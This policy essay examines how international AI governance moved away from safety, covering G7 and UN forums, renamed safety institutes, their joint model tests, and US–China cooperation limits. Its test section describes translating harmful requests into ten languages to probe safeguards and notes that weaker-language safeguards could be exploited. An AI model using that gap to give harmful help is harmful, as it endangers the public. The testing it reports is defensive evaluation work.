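Leicht thinks the summits lost their purpose because they attracted more support. On this account, as more governments began to care about AI, they stopped going along with Britain's focus on safety, and France finally took safety off the agenda.

The G7 group of rich democracies offers a test of this explanation because its membership stayed the same. In its 2023 code of conduct, the G7 asked developers to test models for biological threats and for the ability to replicate themselves. In June 2025 its leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that never uses the word "safety", as Kraus (2025) found in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. The statement focuses mainly on the strain on power grids and the danger of missing out on the technology. The members of a forum can evidently lose interest in frontier risk even when no one new joins.

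Present harms and frontier risk both disappeared from the G7's agenda, so present harms did not push frontier risk off it either. The G7's 2025 statement mentions neither deepfake fraud nor biological weapons. The same happened at the Munich Security Conference, where leading AI companies signed a pledge in 2024 to limit the use of AI-made content to deceive voters. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and the 2025 conference made no effort to replace it. In both forums, economic ambition displaced both kinds of risk.

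Kraus attributes much of this shift to the Trump administration, which regards foreign regulation as a threat to American companies. But France had shifted earlier, when it opposed binding rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act a few months after Mistral raised €105 million. Competition with China and lobbying by companies much larger than Mistral also contributed.

Adding a present harm to an agreement on frontier risk can lose a government's support as well as gain it. Part of Kraus's explanation is that some American Republicans believe "AI safety" is often a cover for left-wing social policy. The G7's code covers misinformation, diversity and climate change as well as biological threats, and the administration's AI plan criticises vague codes that "promote cultural agendas". Kraus suggests that officials may therefore distrust any discussion of AI risk, even when only a small part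 of it touches on those subjects. The administration also had commercial reasons to resist such agreements, so it is hard to judge how much combining the issues mattered. Scams and child abuse images would probably meet less opposition in Washington than misinformation does.

### The first UN Global Dialogue

The United Nations has since opened a forum with a much wider membership, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

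Speakers raised both kinds of risk. UN News previewed the meeting with a warning of possible "catastrophic harm" in an article that Global Issues republished as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI warned on the opening day that safeguards were failing to keep pace with what models can do. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said that reportedly 99% of deepfakes are sexual and 96% target women and girls, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

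The co-chairs then identified four areas where views were converging, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development, if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Countries differ greatly in computing power, data and skills, and need investment and cooperation to close the gaps.
- Human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, and children in particular need protection.
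- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Catastrophic risk is not on the list. This fits Chatham House's warning that UN negotiations on AI tend towards whatever every member can accept. The omission is weak evidence of displacement, though, because the UN set up the Dialogue to discuss AI in general, whereas the summits began with a focus on frontier risk.

The meeting may still have helped with frontier risk in a way that a narrower one could not. The panel's 40 experts described the gap between capabilities and safeguards to all 163 delegations, most of which probably came from countries without an AI safety institute. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the meeting a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to cooperation are narrowing.

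### The institutes and their network

The institutes have kept more of their original purpose than the summits. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the institute was the first in the world and would build the government's own ability to test frontier models. The United States set up an institute the same month.

Leaders at the Seoul summit agreed that they wanted an international network of AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. The network immediately took on a present harm when members and other funders announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, including deepfakes.

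Three name changes followed. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. The institute still addressed some present harms, setting up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child abuse images. In effect, it replaced present harms that had become politically divisive with ones that almost everyone wants to stop. It also kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks.

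In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It continued to assess models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and gained the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This new task makes it an awkward partner for institutes that advise regulators.

The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name fairly describes its joint work, which is mostly about how to test models and compare the results. The change may also have made it easier for the American institute to stay, since Leicht reports that the US government had nearly closed that institute by accident.

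### Three joint tests

In November 2024, experts from the network's American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test on one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a given text. They used two existing testing programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The experts found that small differences in method could change the results, so two institutes could disagree about a model without either having made a mistake.

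In early 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which examined whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Participants chose two models whose weights anyone can download and translated requests for harmful help into ten languages, including Farsi, Malay, Swahili and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. The requests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards. An AI model and human reviewers both judged the answers. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm, and the AI judge was more reliable in some languages than in others.

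The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyber security. The institutes ran both open and closed models on tasks from public collections. They paid more attention to how to run such tests than to which model did best.

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt has a 20% chance of recording a success, while one that allows ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of recording at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Unless the institutes agree on the number of attempts, one government may consider the agent safe and another may consider it dangerous.

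Much of this skill could carry over to frontier risk. The same disagreement about attempts would arise in a test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The language exercise is relevant too, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask in the language where the safeguards are weakest.

However, the most experienced institutes worked on dangerous capabilities before the exercises on languages and fraud, so they applied skills from frontier risk to present harms, not the reverse. The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model for abilities in biology, hacking and AI development before its release in December 2024. Britain's institute had also built Inspect for its own evaluations before the network used it.

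Newer testers, such as Kenya's, may have learned more from the exercises than experienced ones did. If they later tested whether a model refuses requests in Swahili for instructions on making a pathogen, that would be a clear case of spillover. None of the three exercises covered biological weapons or loss of control. The cyber tests come closest to testing for frontier risk, but hacking is also a present harm.

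The United States helped lead the pilot but is not among the named participants in the second and third exercises. The work on present harms therefore continued without the government of the country where most leading developers are based.

### What rivals can share

China is outside the network, and closer cooperation with it would be risky for the members. Bucknall and colleagues examine four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give a rival the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They then assess four kinds of technical safety work for these risks.

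They judge verification to be one of the easier kinds. It means confirming a claim that a developer or government has made, such as how much computing power a training run used. Research on verification is unlikely to make anyone's models more capable. A rival could still build a hidden way to fake compliance into the tools, so they suggest developing them in public and paying people to find flaws.

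Protocols are also fairly easy, because they mostly record what both sides already know. Examples include a common definition of an AI incident and standards for what a developer's safety plan should contain.

Sharing infrastructure is harder, since a computing cluster meant for safety research could also train dangerous models. Cooperating on evaluations is harder still in some areas, because the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model can help a rival improve its own, and a realistic test of cyber attacks may require knowledge of a country's networks. Tests for false or biased content reveal much less sensitive information.

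In the early 1960s the United States set a precedent for sharing less risky knowledge by giving the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

This analysis counts against the stepping-stone view. The United States and China could safely start with joint tests for false or biased content, but might have to stop at hacking or biological weapons, because those subjects are secret and practice on easier tests would not change that. Protocols look more promising, because a common format for reporting incidents could cover both an AI-assisted scam and a model that escapes from a test.

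### The limit set by Washington and Beijing

Chatham House and Leicht go further and argue that the rivalry limits what any other government can achieve, at least until a crisis makes failing to act clearly worse than coordinating.

Leicht adds that Washington and Beijing could see any proposal from a middle power (a country with some influence but no leading AI developers) as an attempt to catch up with them. The United States would also distrust any country that followed a Chinese-led process, and few governments want to risk their supply of American chips. By this argument, even a well-run institute in Seoul or Nairobi can't bring the two powers closer to accepting inspections.

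The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which required little of them, and the New Delhi declaration, which required even less. They have reached their more specific agreements directly with each other. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The protocol on keeping advanced models from terrorists, which Washington announced in May 2026, also came from talks between the two governments.

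The limit is probably not absolute, because Kinne's research on treaties suggests that two governments that distrust each other can learn from a partner they share. Britain could play that role in AI. Its institute has tested models with the American one, and Britain had held a first dialogue on AI with China by August 2025. But a shared partner could only help two governments that already had some interest in an agreement.

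### Detecting and responding

Middle powers reply that they can prepare to notice and contain a dangerous incident even if they cannot prevent one. They can train testers, appoint a duty officer or agree on a reporting format without a treaty with the United States or China. They can also test any model with downloadable weights without asking its developer, as the network did in its language exercise.

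Leicht accepts part of this reply. Crisis talks may depend on countries with experience as negotiators, such as Switzerland, Qatar or India, and the talks will go badly if those countries' officials first learn about frontier AI during the crisis. Leicht's model is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and won the support of the United States, China and Russia. The agreement did not last, and Leicht takes this as a reason to prepare better.

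Ministers from smaller states made a similar case at the New Delhi summit, in a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Josephine Teo of Singapore said that small states cannot dictate how others build AI but can find out which safeguards work. She compared this with aviation, where regulators use research and simulation to set the distance between aircraft. Gobind Singh Deo of Malaysia, which proposed the ASEAN AI Safety Network, warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them.

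Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for frontier risk at the end of August 2026, using public information on 22 indicators. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on testing models and verifying developers' claims. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study counts published arrangements, so it may miss informal ones and include some that exist only on paper.

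Incident reporting is also where work on present harms could help most directly. At the New Delhi session, OECD head Mathias Cormann, whose organisation is made up of mostly rich countries, described a common framework for reporting AI incidents that could grow into an international response centre. Staff at such a centre could practise on frequent, minor incidents, much as the AHA Centre does on floods and storms. The response centre would need reports from developers as well as governments. After the Medicare breach, it could have alerted Australia sooner only if OpenAI had been required to report to it.
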